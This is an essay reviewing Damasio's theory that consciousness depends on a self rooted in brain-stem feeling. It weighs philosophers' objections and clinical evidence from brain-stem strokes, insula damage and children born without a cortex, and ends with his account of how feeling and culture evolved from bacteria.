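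The new scheme also allowed for consciousness in more animals. Damasio told Hustvedt that he used to think consciousness was a late development and largely human, but that he now thought all mammals, birds and reptiles had it.

A reviewer at Cogsci.nl wondered whether Damasio meant that there are three distinct selves or only divided a continuum into three for clarity. The answer affects whether experience needs a self. If a primordial feeling already counts as a little bit of self, then every experience involves a self by Damasio's definition. But if the self begins only with the core self, then primordial feelings are experiences that come before it.

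### Block's objection

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, reviewed the book for the New York Times. He objected that Damasio had described self-consciousness, and that phenomenal consciousness, such as the taste of a lemon, may occur without it.

Damasio defines consciousness as a mental state that includes knowing that one exists and that there are things around one. Searle doubted that this definition fitted his dog Gilbert. Gilbert is plainly conscious, but it is unclear in what sense he knows that he exists.

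Block had argued the general point before the book appeared, in *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness*, using the case of G.K., a patient with an injury to the parietal lobe, near the top and back of the brain. G.K. can identify a single object on either side of him. When there is one on each side, he says he sees only the one on the right. Yet if the object on the left is a face, a brain region that responds to faces becomes nearly as active as it does when he reports seeing a face. Perhaps G.K. experiences the face but has no way of knowing that he does.

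If G.K. had an experience he could not know about, what would make it his? Block answers that it would occupy a place in his visual field, to the left of other things that he can report. A visual field is real and measurable (people looking straight ahead see to about 100 degrees at the side and about 60 degrees above). Block claims only that the idea is coherent, not that G.K. has the experience.

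If he is right, an image can be mine just because it belongs with my other images, without any process that makes me feel it is mine. This is a serious alternative to Damasio's "decisive step", which assumes that an image has to acquire an owner.

Block also mentions pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients feel pain but do not mind it. Some describe the pain as if it were hurting someone else. In this debate, they are the nearest example of people who have an experience without the sense that it is theirs. Their pain loses both its unpleasantness and the sense of ownership, as we would expect if Damasio is right that feelings of good and bad make an experience one's own. But the patients still feel the pain, so at least one image can remain conscious without that sense of ownership. Damasio could answer that they feel anything at all because the rest of their self is intact. His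 theory is about creatures with no self, whereas these patients have lost only the ownership of a pain.

### Losing oneself in a task

Block's experimental evidence comes from *When the Brain Loses Its Self*, a 2006 paper by Ilan Goldberg, Michal Harel and Rafael Malach of the Weizmann Institute of Science. They were testing whether awareness requires some sort of inner observer. They scanned nine people, according to Scientific American.

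The volunteers looked at pictures and listened to short clips of music. The Neurocritic's *Lose Yourself* (2006) describes the conditions. In the categorisation task they pressed a button to say whether each picture showed an animal and whether each clip contained a trumpet. In one version a new item came every three seconds, and in another every second. In the introspection task the volunteers saw and heard the same items at the slower rate, but had to think about their own emotional reaction to each one and rate it. (The Neurocritic gives the ratings as high or low, Block as positive, negative or neutral.)

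Introspection produced more activity than slow categorisation across a wide area of the frontal lobes, including the superior frontal gyrus (a ridge along the top of the brain) and a region extending to the front of the insula. No part of the cortex was more active during slow categorisation than during introspection. The superior frontal gyrus was less active during categorisation than at rest, and the faster version of the task produced more activity in the sensory and motor regions. The Weizmann Institute's *Lost in Thought* (2006) describes the areas related to the self as vigorously suppressed, not merely inactive.

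Consistent with this, the volunteers rated their self-awareness as high during introspection and low during categorisation. Block adds that clips from *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* activate the same outward-looking system as the categorisation task, so pressing buttons at speed is not the whole explanation.

Block concludes that theories which put "any sense of self" into experience are wrong-headed. The volunteers presumably saw the animals and heard the trumpets while the brain regions they used for thinking about themselves were suppressed. He grants that their experiences may still have been part of the connected series of mental states that makes up a person. The result counts against higher-order theories that explain consciously seeing a dog as having a thought like "I am seeing a dog."

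It is much less of a problem for Damasio. The blogger behind The Neurocritic thought the result was obvious, because nobody has the mental resources to reflect on herself and do a demanding perceptual task at the same time, or at least not well. That is fair as far as reflection goes, since the volunteers' brain activity showed that they had stopped reflecting on themselves. But the design could not show whether a thinner sense of self remained, because a comparison between two tasks shows only how they differ. If the volunteers had a constant background feeling of their own bodies, it would have been present in both tasks and in the resting state, and so would have cancelled out. The reported differences are also all in the cortex, whereas Damasio puts the beginnings of the self in the brain stem.

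Damasio's 2010 scheme fits the result. On his account, a person absorbed in spotting animals would still have a core self, which each new picture renews, while her autobiographical self would fade because she has no use for it. The posteromedial cortex, which he thought coordinates the autobiographical self, is among the regions that typically become less active when people concentrate on the outside world.

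Christoff and colleagues made a fuller case against the conclusion that absorbed people lose themselves. They borrowed William James's distinction between the "Me", the self a person can think about, and the "I", the self that does the thinking and acting. Judging one's own personality concerns the "Me". The experiments on absorption show that people think less about the "Me", but they don't test the "I".

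They also propose a mechanism for the "I". When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it keeps a copy of the command and compares it with the sensations that follow. Sensations that match the command come from the creature's own action, and the rest come from the world. If I bite a lemon, my brain links the taste to the bite, and I experience the taste from the perspective of the one who bit. They think the regulation of the body does the same job at a more basic level, since the brain constantly compares its adjustments with their effects on the body, and they cite Damasio's work on this point. On this view, volunteers who press a button for every animal should have more of the "I" than usual.

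This was an opinion article and reported no experiment to test the prediction. The mechanism also falls short of what Damasio needs. A robot vacuum cleaner can compare its motor commands with its wheel readings to tell its own movement from a push, but few people would infer that it experiences itself as the one cleaning. So a brain can distinguish self from non-self without anyone experiencing the distinction. Christoff and colleagues leave open whether some conscious processes lack even a minimal self.

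### The minimal self

Hustvedt pointed out in a published reply to Block's review that Damasio's self has proto, core and autobiographical layers. Block's objection applies to the autobiographical self, which can reflect on itself and knows that it has a past. But Damasio never said that we need an autobiographical self to see a colour.

Hustvedt and Damasio had already agreed on something similar before the review. In a conversation recorded for Big Think in July 2010, Hustvedt spoke of "an unconscious part of the self that is not reflective", and Damasio agreed. In their later dialogue she called dogs, cats and even snails conscious, although they do not recognise themselves in mirrors and cannot imagine how they look from outside.

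The minimal self was already in Damasio's 1999 book, so he did not invent it later to get around Block. Metzinger reported in *The Hint Half Guessed* that, for Damasio, the presence of the self is often subtle and implicit but still turns mere wakefulness into consciousness.

So Hustvedt is right that Damasio did not mean reflection. Block denies that experience needs any sense of self, thick or thin, but the experiment he relies on tested the thick kind, so it gives no evidence that experience can occur without the thin kind.

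The psychologist Alison Gopnik reached a similar position to Block's from another direction. In her review, as summarised by Conscious Entities, she treated self-aware thought as an addition to consciousness. Its basis is the state in which we take things in without consciously reviewing them, an idea she credits to the philosopher David Hume and to Buddhists. Damasio could accept nearly all of that, and would add that the person taking things in also feels her body at the same time. Gopnik also found the book a set of small variations on his earlier writing. That seems too harsh, because Damasio moved feeling from the top of his 1999 scheme to the bottom of his 2010 one, which changes what the theory has to explain.

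### Is the theory circular?

Searle objected to Damasio's formula that adding a self to a mind produces consciousness. For the formula to work, he argued, we must be able to describe the mind and the self without assuming that either is already conscious. If the self is not conscious, Damasio has not explained how combining it with an unconscious mind produces experience, and if it is, he is using consciousness to explain consciousness. Searle thought the text implied that the self is already conscious, because Damasio describes even its lowest level in terms of feeling and emotion.

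Searle also asks what makes the brain's maps mental when they are unconscious, as Damasio says they can be. The image on the retina is a kind of map, but it is only a stage in seeing, and nobody would call it a thought or a perception. For Searle, an unconscious state is mental only if the brain could produce it in a conscious form. A man in dreamless sleep still believes that George Washington was the first president, because he could tell you so if you woke him. Damasio could adopt this test without much loss. It would count the map of the strap on the walker's shoulder as mental, since she would feel the strap if she attended to it, but it would exclude the retinal image.

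The circularity is harder to deal with. Damasio could say, without contradiction, that the self is not conscious. Searle himself believes that brain processes cause consciousness, and single nerve cells presumably feel nothing, so at some point unconscious parts must combine into something conscious. But we would then want to know why this combination does it. Block raises the same objection to higher-order theories, asking why, if a thought and a perception can each be unconscious, putting one on top of the other should make anything felt. The same question applies to combining a body map with an image of a stream.

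If the self is instead conscious from the start, because it begins with primordial feelings, then consciousness exists before the self meets the mind, and their meeting cannot create it. Searle is therefore right that the formula is circular. But the book also contains a two-part explanation in which neither part assumes what it is meant to explain. The loop between body and brain stem is meant to explain why there is feeling. The self process is meant to explain how, given feeling, images of streams and sheep come to be felt as somebody's.

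Searle quotes a passage from Damasio that he calls stunning. It concerns what Damasio labels Qualia II, the problem of why there should be any feelings at all. Damasio writes that the design of the nervous system provides "a sense of pure experience", and that once a protagonist has joined the process, the self claims the experience. Read literally, this means the experience exists before its owner does. Searle rightly saw an inconsistency with the rest of the book. Damasio also agrees here with Block that there can be experience without a self, at least if "self" means a protagonist.

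The drawback is that the account now depends entirely on the loop between body and brain, and Damasio says little in the book about why a loop should feel like anything. An insulin pump also forms a loop with a body, since it alters the blood sugar that it measures.

Searle prefers to reverse Damasio's order. He suggests that ordinary consciousness comes with a sense of self but some pathological forms do not, which is why people can lose that sense and remain conscious. He considers this more plausible than Damasio's view but does not argue for it at length. If such cases exist, they count against Damasio's formula that consciousness is mind plus self. They would count against his idea of primordial feelings only if the patients had lost those too.

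### Facts or words

Much of the disagreement is about the word "self". Block and Gopnik mean the self that people are aware of when they think about themselves, and they are right that experience can occur without it. Damasio and Hustvedt mean something that a reptile could have. If a primordial feeling counts as a self, then a thirsty lizard has one, and Block need not object, because this only reflects how Damasio uses the word.

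But there is an underlying factual disagreement, more about vision and hearing than about thirst, over whether the walker sees the stream only because she also feels her body. Block had allowed for this possibility in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007). He separated the brain activity that makes an experience the one it is, such as seeing a face and not a house, from the background that any experience requires. If Damasio was right that all experience needs a sense of self, Block wrote, that sense would be part of the background.

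He also warned that a condition can be necessary for something without being part of it. Brain activity needs a supply of blood, but nobody thinks the blood supply is part of what it is to see red. Bodily feeling could likewise keep the brain in a condition to see while contributing nothing to what seeing is like. Damasio makes the stronger claim that the feeling is in the experience and makes it the walker's own. Neither side cites a result that distinguishes these two possibilities.

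Part of Damasio's claim is easier to test. If feeling begins in the brain stem, a person who has lost the insula should still be able to feel thirsty, and damage in the upper brain stem should do far more harm than damage of the same size in the cortex.

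## 2000 to 2026: what brain damage shows about where feeling arises

Damasio, Grabowski, Bechara and colleagues (2000, *Subcortical and cortical brain activity during the feeling of self-generated emotions*) scanned 41 volunteers as they relived strong emotions. Both the somatosensory cortices and the upper brain stem were active, so the scans could not show whether feeling arises in the cortex or the brain stem.

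Brain damage can separate the two, because a stroke or an infection may destroy part of one and leave the other working.

### Strokes in the brain stem

Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, reviewed the scans of 47 people who had had a stroke in the brain stem. They traced each injury onto very detailed images of a single control brain stem, which they later sliced and examined under a microscope. This let them work out which nuclei each stroke had damaged.

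Nine of the 47 were in a coma, neither awake nor aware, and the location of the damage largely explained why the other 38 were not. The important nuclei lie in the *tegmentum*, the core and rear of the brain stem. All nine comatose patients had damage there, seven of them on both sides. In four it lay in the pons, the middle part of the brain stem, and in five it extended from the upper pons into the midbrain above. Of the 38 who were not in a coma, 29 had no damage to the tegmentum, and the other nine had only very small damage on one side.

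The lesions of the comatose patients overlapped most around the parabrachial nucleus, which receives signals from inside the body, and a few neighbouring groups of cells. Four of these patients also developed a dangerously high temperature without any infection, and died. So the tissue that keeps a person conscious lies very close to tissue that regulates body temperature. This fits Damasio's view that consciousness grew out of the regulation of life, although neighbouring nuclei can also have separate functions.

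A stroke further forward, in the front of the pons, can cause locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious and can reason but cannot speak or move anything except, usually, her eyes. She may be able to answer questions by blinking. The injury cuts the pathways that carry commands to the muscles but spares the tegmentum behind them, so signals from the heart, lungs and gut can still reach it.

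*A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (2016) later narrowed down the critical area. It compared 12 brain-stem lesions that had caused comas with 24 that had not, and found that damage to one small region in the upper, outer part of the pontine tegmentum was significantly associated with coma. It then used scans of healthy people to find the parts of the cortex whose activity is correlated with that region's. These included the front of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, the regions that Damasio's main opponent on this question had in mind.

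### Craig and the insula

The neuroanatomist Bud Craig argued from the brain's wiring that the insula makes feelings conscious. Signals about pain, temperature and the state of the organs travel to the back of the insula, which maps the body in an orderly way. The middle of the insula represents these signals again, combined with others, and the front adds still more, including the person's emotions. Craig thought the front of the insula, on both sides of the brain, ends up representing everything the person feels at that moment. He called this representation "the sentient self".

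On this view, signals about the walker's dry mouth first reach the back of her insula, and she feels thirsty only once the front has combined them with her tiredness and her worry about the distance to the village.

Brain scans gave Craig a good deal of support. When researchers applied painful heat to one hand, the back of the insula on the opposite side responded, along with the middle of the insula on both sides. The front of the right insula also responded when the person paid attention to the pain. In another experiment, the front of the insula responded both to a harmless stretching of the gullet and to pictures of frightened faces. It responded more strongly when the two occurred together, as we would expect of a region that combines bodily and emotional signals.

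*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases of pain asymbolia, in which patients feel pain without minding it. These patients often had damage to the insula, but it usually extended into the parietal lobe and the second somatosensory region, so the insula damage may not have caused the condition. Studies of pain after insula damage had also involved damage on only one side, so the intact insula on the other side could have been producing the pain.

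Craig's theory makes a clear prediction, which is that a person without an insula on either side should feel nothing.

### Two patients without an insula

Herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that kills brain tissue, can destroy the same region on both sides of the brain, which strokes rarely do. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, describe a patient who lost both insulae to the infection. They found that all aspects of the patient's feeling were intact.

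But this patient, known as B, still had a lot of other cortex. According to *Designing Brains for Pain*, which defends the insula's part in a circuit for pain, the second somatosensory region was normal on both sides, as was the middle of the cingulate cortex on the right. The paper also criticises the lack of precise measurements of B's lesions and of controlled tests of B's sense of pain. It notes that Damasio and his colleagues had admitted that the remaining cortex might have produced the pain, perhaps after reorganising itself.

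Researchers tested a second patient, whom they call R or Roger, much more thoroughly. He caught the same infection in 1980, at age 28. It destroyed about 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of the anterior cingulate cortex and all of the amygdala on both sides, along with much of the inner front part of his brain and the hippocampus, which he needed to make new memories. His intelligence stayed within the normal range. A small island of insula survived on the left, but its activity did not rise and fall with activity in the regions it normally works with, and the researchers suspected it was not working at all.

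In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) investigated how much of Roger's self had survived. Damasio was a co-author, and the paper divides self-awareness into levels that closely follow his.

To test the most basic level of self-awareness, an experimenter secretly rubbed black eye shadow on Roger's nose while pretending to wipe it with a tissue. Fifteen minutes later, when he could not have remembered this, Roger sat down at a mirror, wiped his nose and said, "I wonder how that got there?" On two consecutive days he picked himself out of 32 photographs without error, even in pictures taken decades after his memory failed. When the researchers cropped the pictures to show only faces, he recognised himself in only half of them, but he never mistook anyone else for himself. Like most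 people, he was more ticklish when someone else tickled him than when he tickled himself. He also judged how much he controlled a moving box on a screen as well as healthy people did.

Results at the higher levels were more mixed. Roger described his personality almost identically a year apart, but his mother and sister described him as more outgoing and less conscientious than he described himself. He had lost his senses of smell and taste and did not know it. He could not identify a lemon under his nose while blindfolded, but when he saw it he said he could smell it perfectly well. He could still talk thoughtfully about himself, and when an interviewer suggested that his mind might be somebody else's, he asked when the transplant had taken place.

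The neuropsychologist Mark Solms and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp quoted this interview to argue against Craig in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (2012). They described the patient's insula as totally destroyed, which slightly overstates the damage.

These tests show that Roger knew who he was. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015), Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues tested whether he could suffer by asking him to keep one hand in circulating water at 0°C for as long as he could. He did this on four separate days, each time after putting the hand in warm water, and a curtain kept him from seeing which tank was which. During each test he moved a slider to show how intense the pain was or, on other days, how unpleasant. The researchers repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because he forgot them.

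Roger rated the warm water at or near zero. He rated the ice water 10 out of 10 in three trials and 8.7 in the fourth. He shouted and groaned, his heart sped up, and his face showed about as much pain as healthy men's faces do. He kept his hand in the ice water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for a group of 29 healthy men. Those men had an average age of 29 and Roger was 55, so age may explain some of the difference. But he plainly felt pain and disliked it. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the missing regions normally help control pain.

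Roger's case is strong evidence against Craig's claim that the insula is necessary for feeling, but much weaker evidence that the cortex is unnecessary. Roger still had the primary somatosensory cortex on both sides, the second somatosensory region on the left, some tissue next to the lost cingulate cortex, and most of the back of his brain. Any of these might have contributed to his pain, as might his largely intact brain stem and thalamus. The researchers tried to find out by scanning his brain during painful stimulation, but he could not keep still.

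He had also had 27 years to adapt. Feinstein and colleagues think his brain had probably reorganised itself, and they argue that if other regions could take over, the lost ones cannot have been necessary. That is correct, but the insula may still produce pain in a brain where it is intact, just as a woman who learns to write with her left hand after losing her right may once have written with her right.

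### Children born with almost no cortex

To find out whether feeling needs any cortex, we have to look at people who have hardly any. In October 2004, the Swedish neuroscientist Björn Merker spent a week with children who had hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which a stroke before birth, or some other early accident, destroys nearly all of the cortex and fluid fills the space. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* puts the loss at roughly 80 per cent of the brain.

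Merker joined five families on a trip to Disney World with their children, aged ten months to five years, and took four hours of video. He had also read more than 26,000 messages in an online group for parents and carers and kept about 1,200 that described how the children behaved.

Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, quotes his report at length. The children smiled and laughed when pleased, and cried and arched their backs when not. They responded differently to familiar people, and some preferred a particular toy or tune. An adult who knew a child well could build up a game until the child went from smiling to giggling to great excitement. A few had learned to kick at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or to press a switch that started a toy.

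Some of them also had absence seizures, and their parents could tell when a child stopped responding and when she started again. Merker thought this was important because a child who can lose consciousness for a few seconds must have had it before. But the parents saw only changes in the child's responses, and whether those responses were ever conscious is the point in dispute.

*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews similar evidence from rats whose cortex researchers had removed. A casual visitor would not notice anything wrong with these rats in their cages. They climb, groom, swim, fight, play and mate, and females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise young.

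Merker concluded that the upper brain stem supports a basic kind of consciousness, because that is where an animal's needs, its possible targets and its possible actions come together. He gives breathing as an example. We do not notice it as long as the gases in our blood stay within normal limits. When they go outside those limits, we feel a panic that drives us to act at once. This is close to Damasio's view of thirst, and it requires no intelligence.

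The psychologist Anton Coenen objected in his reply to Merker, *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (2007), that being awake is different from having phenomenal consciousness. He agreed that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but said Merker's argument depended on phenomenal consciousness.

In *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a philosopher accepted that the children are awake, express emotions and have preferences, but thought it hard to tell whether they experience anything when they cannot say so. He proposed checking whether their sleep has phases that differ as dreaming sleep differs from deep sleep, which would be some evidence of experience. The evidence would be weak, because the brain stem controls the switch between those phases and a child might go through them without dreaming.

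The children's behaviour makes it hard to believe that they feel nothing, and many people believe that dogs have feelings on similar evidence. But a dog has a cortex, and these children are missing the part of the brain whose role in feeling is in dispute. They also lost it so early that the rest of the brain may have developed unusually.

### Panksepp and the deep sources of emotion

Jaak Panksepp reached the same conclusion as Merker from his research on animal emotions. He had found, for example, that young rats still play after losing their cortex. In their joint paper, he and Solms called the view that consciousness arises in the cortex simply mistaken.

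He relied heavily on evidence from electrical stimulation. When researchers pass a weak current through the upper brain stem or the region just above it, animals explore, attack, flee or defend themselves in a coordinated and natural way. Stimulation elsewhere tends to produce fragments of behaviour. This is good evidence that emotions, in Damasio's sense of observable changes in body and behaviour, originate deep in the brain. It doesn't show that feelings do, because an attacking rat might behave like an angry animal without feeling rage.

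Human patients can say whether they feel an emotion or only show its outward signs. *Affect before diagnosis*, a 2026 paper in Panksepp's tradition, describes seizures that begin in the hypothalamus and make people laugh or cry. Some of these patients say they felt amused or sad. Doctors treating Parkinson's disease have also set off laughter by stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure under the thalamus, and the patients said they felt amused. Others cried during stimulation without feeling sad.

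The patients who cried without feeling sad show that a signal from deep in the brain can cause an emotion without the matching feeling, so something further has to happen before a person feels it. Panksepp could say that the current hit the circuit for crying and missed the one for sadness, which may lie close by. Someone who thinks feeling arises in the cortex could say that the signal has to reach the cortex, which all these patients still had.

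Evidence from cortical damage supports Panksepp more clearly. The 2021 review *The Neuropsychology of Emotion and Emotion Regulation* concludes that injuries to the cortex distort patients' emotional lives in many ways but do not stop them from having emotional experiences.

### How Damasio's view moved

In the 1990s Damasio placed feeling mainly in the somatosensory cortices, including the insula. In *Looking for Spinoza* (2003) he still gave the insula so much importance that Feinstein and colleagues say Roger's case refutes his view as well as Craig's. By 2010 Damasio held that feeling originates in the upper brain stem.

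Damasio and his colleagues explain the revised view in their paper on patient B. They suggest that feeling arises first in the nuclei of the brain stem, which receive signals from the body before the cortex does, and that the cortex then repeats the feeling. On this account, the brain stem provides basic feelings, and the cortex connects them to thinking, such as making decisions and imagining things. The walker's brain stem would be enough to make her thirsty, but she would need her cortex to weigh the thirst against her memory of being ill.

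This still leaves a large role for the cortex. In the same year, Damasio and Carvalho wrote that the basis of feelings lies at every level of the nervous system, from single nerve cells upwards. They also mentioned that mammals without a cortex still behave purposefully, in a way consistent with feeling and consciousness. Merker and Panksepp had relied on this kind of evidence.

Damasio has since become more confident about the brain stem. In September 2026 he told Nautilus that his group had investigated many patients who had completely lost consciousness, and that all of them had damage to the brain stem and not the cortex. He granted that very large or multiple injuries to the cortex impair consciousness, but said that only damage to the brain stem "eradicates consciousness once and forever".

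### Is the brain stem only a power supply?

Critics think the brain stem may be necessary for consciousness without producing it, just as a lamp needs its cable but the cable does not produce light. Christof Koch, who worked closely with Francis Crick on the problem, calls the brain stem's deep nuclei "enablers" of consciousness that provide none of its content. On his view, coma shows that the cortex needs the brain stem to work, but not where feeling arises.

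Solms thinks neuroscientists adopted the distinction between the level and contents of consciousness for a bad reason. The older theory held that signals from the senses keep the cortex conscious, so cutting them off should put an animal to sleep. Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found that it did not, and that the brain stem was keeping the animal awake. Instead of giving up the theory, researchers said that the brain stem sets the level of consciousness and the cortex supplies its contents. Solms may well be right about how the distinction arose, but the distinction could still be correct.

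The strokes that Parvizi and Damasio studied cannot show whether the comatose patients lost consciousness because they lost feeling or because nothing was keeping the cortex awake. Philippi and colleagues stress that the nuclei Damasio connects with primordial feelings, such as the parabrachial nucleus, are different from those of the reticular activating system, the network that keeps the forebrain awake. But the comatose patients' lesions overlapped on both sets of nuclei.

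Solms notes that the smallest injuries that cause coma are in or near the parabrachial nucleus, which favours Damasio a little, though much depends on what counts as "near". There is also direct evidence that damage to the brain stem affects the cortex. In *Morphological and electroencephalographic correlates in patients with disorders of consciousness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the thickness and electrical activity of the cortex in 24 people with prolonged loss or impairment of consciousness after bleeding in the brain stem and in 29 healthy people. The researchers see the failure of the activating system as the main link between the injury and later changes in the cortex.

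Roger was wide awake despite having lost nearly all of the front of his insula and his anterior cingulate cortex. His case rules out one version of the power-supply theory, in which damage to a small region of the brain stem causes coma by cutting off those two areas, which normally work in step with it. If the brain stem is a power supply, it must also supply something else.

When doctors stimulate the brain near the top of the brain stem, they can make a person amused, frightened or severely depressed. This also doesn't fit the comparison with a cable, since more current only makes a lamp brighter. The deep brain therefore influences which feeling a person has as well as how awake she is. It might still influence feelings by acting on the cortex.

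### Awake without any sign of awareness

If basic feelings arise in the brain stem, a person whose brain stem works should have them even when much of the rest of her brain has been destroyed. Patients in a vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, seem to contradict this. They open their eyes and are awake at times, because the arousal systems of the brain stem still function, but they show no sign of awareness.

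Panksepp and his colleagues reviewed the damage behind the vegetative state in *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage that typically leads to a persistent vegetative state?* (2007). In some patients, a lack of oxygen has killed cells throughout the cortex. In others, a violent blow has torn the long fibres that connect the cortex to the rest of the brain. A third common pattern is damage to the thalamus, which Lutkenhoff (2015) also found in a large group of patients with lasting disorders of consciousness. About half of those patients had suffered a head injury, and most of the others had suffered a stroke or a loss of oxygen. According to *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, the brains of vegetative patients work much like brains in sleep or under anaesthesia, with poor function in the thalamus and in the frontal and parietal cortex.

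Damasio's statement to Nautilus is hard to reconcile with these patients if they have lost consciousness completely. He could reply that they have not, a possibility Panksepp and his colleagues took seriously enough to discuss its ethical consequences, since a patient who seems unaware might still feel pain or thirst. Damasio could also point out that the brain stem is not always intact in these cases. Severe lack of oxygen can damage it along with the hypothalamus, and head injuries sometimes leave small lesions in it.

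We still need to explain why children with hydranencephaly laugh and cry while adults in a vegetative state do not, even though the adults have often kept more of their cortex. The adults lost cortex suddenly, after their brains had come to depend on it, and many also have damage to the thalamus. Diagnosis may also explain part of the difference. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* reports that doctors often class the children as vegetative just because they lack a cortex. A child's smile doesn't prove that she feels something, and we can conclude little from an adult's silence.

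Damasio's claim is too strong even for coma. According to *Disorders of Consciousness*, widespread damage to both halves of the brain can also cause coma. People often pass from coma into a vegetative state or wake up (*Different diseases, same circuits* (2025)), so "once and forever" describes only the worst cases. His group's published series doesn't justify "every" either, because Parvizi and Damasio chose patients who had had a stroke in the brain stem, so the series cannot show that other injuries never have the same effect.

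Snider, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem*, studied damage to the cortex instead. Of 171 people with cortical lesions, 16 had lost consciousness for a prolonged period, 91 briefly and 64 not at all. No single place in the cortex accounted for the difference. But the lesions that caused a loss of consciousness were in places where, in healthy people, activity tends to fall when activity in the rear of the brain stem rises, and vice versa. So cortical injuries can abolish consciousness for a time, perhaps partly by disrupting the cortex's relation to the brain stem.

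This fits a weaker claim than the one Damasio made to Nautilus. A small injury in a particular part of the brain stem can cause a loss of consciousness that only very extensive damage to the cortex would cause. We would also expect this if all the pathways that keep the cortex awake pass through one narrow place.

### The dispute in 2026

Researchers who place consciousness in the deep brain are still a minority, but they have become harder to ignore. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026), a review in the journal Brain Structure and Function by researchers at the universities of Oviedo and Cape Town, argues that the arousal networks of the upper brain stem and the periaqueductal grey together keep us awake and make being awake feel good or bad. Because these structures mature early, the review suggests that a fetus may have a primitive kind of feeling in the last three months of pregnancy,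 well before its cortex is mature. But if critics are right that the brain stem enables consciousness without producing it, its early maturing does not show that a fetus can feel.

Matthias Michel, a philosopher at MIT and one of those critics, begins with vision, where the evidence is best. Signals from the eye pass through deep structures to the visual cortex and then spread quickly to other areas, apparently without the person being aware of them. People report seeing something only when signals begin to travel back and forth within the cortex. Michel infers that other mammals are probably conscious, as are birds, whose brains have a structure equivalent to the cortex, and that creatures with neither are probably not.

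He explains the behaviour of children with hydranencephaly by comparing it with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. In the same way, the children might react to a tickle without feeling it.

The comparison with blindsight is a fair warning, but it has limits. People with blindsight usually need prompting to guess, whereas some of the children Merker described started games without prompting. Vision may also be a poor guide to feeling. Solms objects that people can perceive things unconsciously but cannot have a feeling they do not feel, and he has built a theory on this point.

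Others interviewed by Scientific American take a middle position. The neuroscientist Anil Seth leans towards the cortex but thinks that neither side has enough evidence, and says he would not be very surprised if the deep brain alone could support some basic forms of consciousness. The philosopher Tim Bayne recalls that when he and Seth reviewed theories of consciousness in 2022, they mentioned the deep brain in only one sentence, in a sidebar. He thinks the debate has opened up since.

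A new method, focused ultrasound, may help. It sends sound waves through the skull and can stimulate a small target deep in the brain without surgery. Michel and the neurophysiologist Daniel Freeman, who disagree about where consciousness arises, have written a paper together on what researchers could learn from it. Michel has said that his confidence would be shaken if a patient who had lost her sense of pain through damage to the cortex felt pain again while researchers stimulated her deep brain. She could describe the pain, which the children with hydranencephaly cannot do, and she would be missing the part of the cortex on which it had seemed to depend. Someone who believes that feeling arises in the cortex might still suspect that her remaining cortex produced the pain.

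## 2018: "The Strange Order of Things" on life, feeling and culture

If feeling begins in the brain stem, it may be very old, since many other animals have brain stems too. In *The Strange Order of Things* (2018), Damasio asked when feeling appeared in the history of life, why evolution kept it, and what humans have done with it. The book covers consciousness less than he first intended because, he told Carroll, he had so much to say about it that he decided to write about it separately.

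The order in the title is the order in which social behaviour, feeling and reasoning evolved. In the opening chapter, reprinted on AbeBooks, Damasio argues that cooperation and the clever defence of territory could have begun in single cells with no mind, although we tend to assume that such behaviour takes thought. On his account, feeling came much later, with nervous systems, and reasoning and language later still. Human cultures came last, and he thinks they needed feeling as much as reasoning.

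### From bacteria to human beings

| What appeared | Rough date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells without a nucleus | 3.8 to 4 billion years ago | Sensing, responding and living in groups |
| Cells with a nucleus, then bodies of many cells | After about 2 billion years ago | Organs, circulation, hormones and immune defences |
| Nervous systems | 500 to 600 million years ago | Coordination of a large body |
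| Maps and images, including maps of the body's interior | From about 540 million years ago | Simple minds and the first feelings |
| Insect societies | 100 million years ago | Divided labour and elaborate nests |
| Human cultures | The last few hundred thousand years | Invention, and deliberate changes to the rules of social life |

Damasio's evidence for the first stage is the behaviour of living bacteria. He told Carroll that they live apart where food is plentiful and form groups when food runs short or something threatens them. The bacteria that infect the throat can line up in a palisade and release chemicals that shield them from the body's defences and antibiotics.

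Bacteria can also respond to their own numbers. In *Mind the Gap*, Gray quotes Damasio's remark that a group may fight for its territory or hold back depending on its strength. Biologists call the mechanism *quorum sensing*. Each cell releases a small molecule, which builds up as the cells multiply. Once there is enough of it, the cells change their behaviour together. In Mindscape's *Bonnie Bassler on How Bacteria Talk and Work Together* (2026), Bassler, a leading researcher in this field, explains how groups of bacteria can do things that single ones cannot.

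According to Woolfson's review in *Nature*, *The messy biological basis of culture*, Damasio also uses the finding that bacteria recognise their kin by the molecules they produce and seem to shun "cheaters". He sees this as a forerunner of a moral attitude.

Researchers can watch living bacteria do these things, and can reasonably suppose that ancient bacteria did something similar. But the link to human morality is weaker. Any creature that needs energy and has enemies may do better in a group, so evolution could have produced cooperation separately in bacteria and in humans. The resemblance would then come from their facing similar problems, not from one kind of cooperation growing out of the other. Damasio told Gardels, in *The Biological Origins Of Culture*, that bacteria do not know what they are doing or why.

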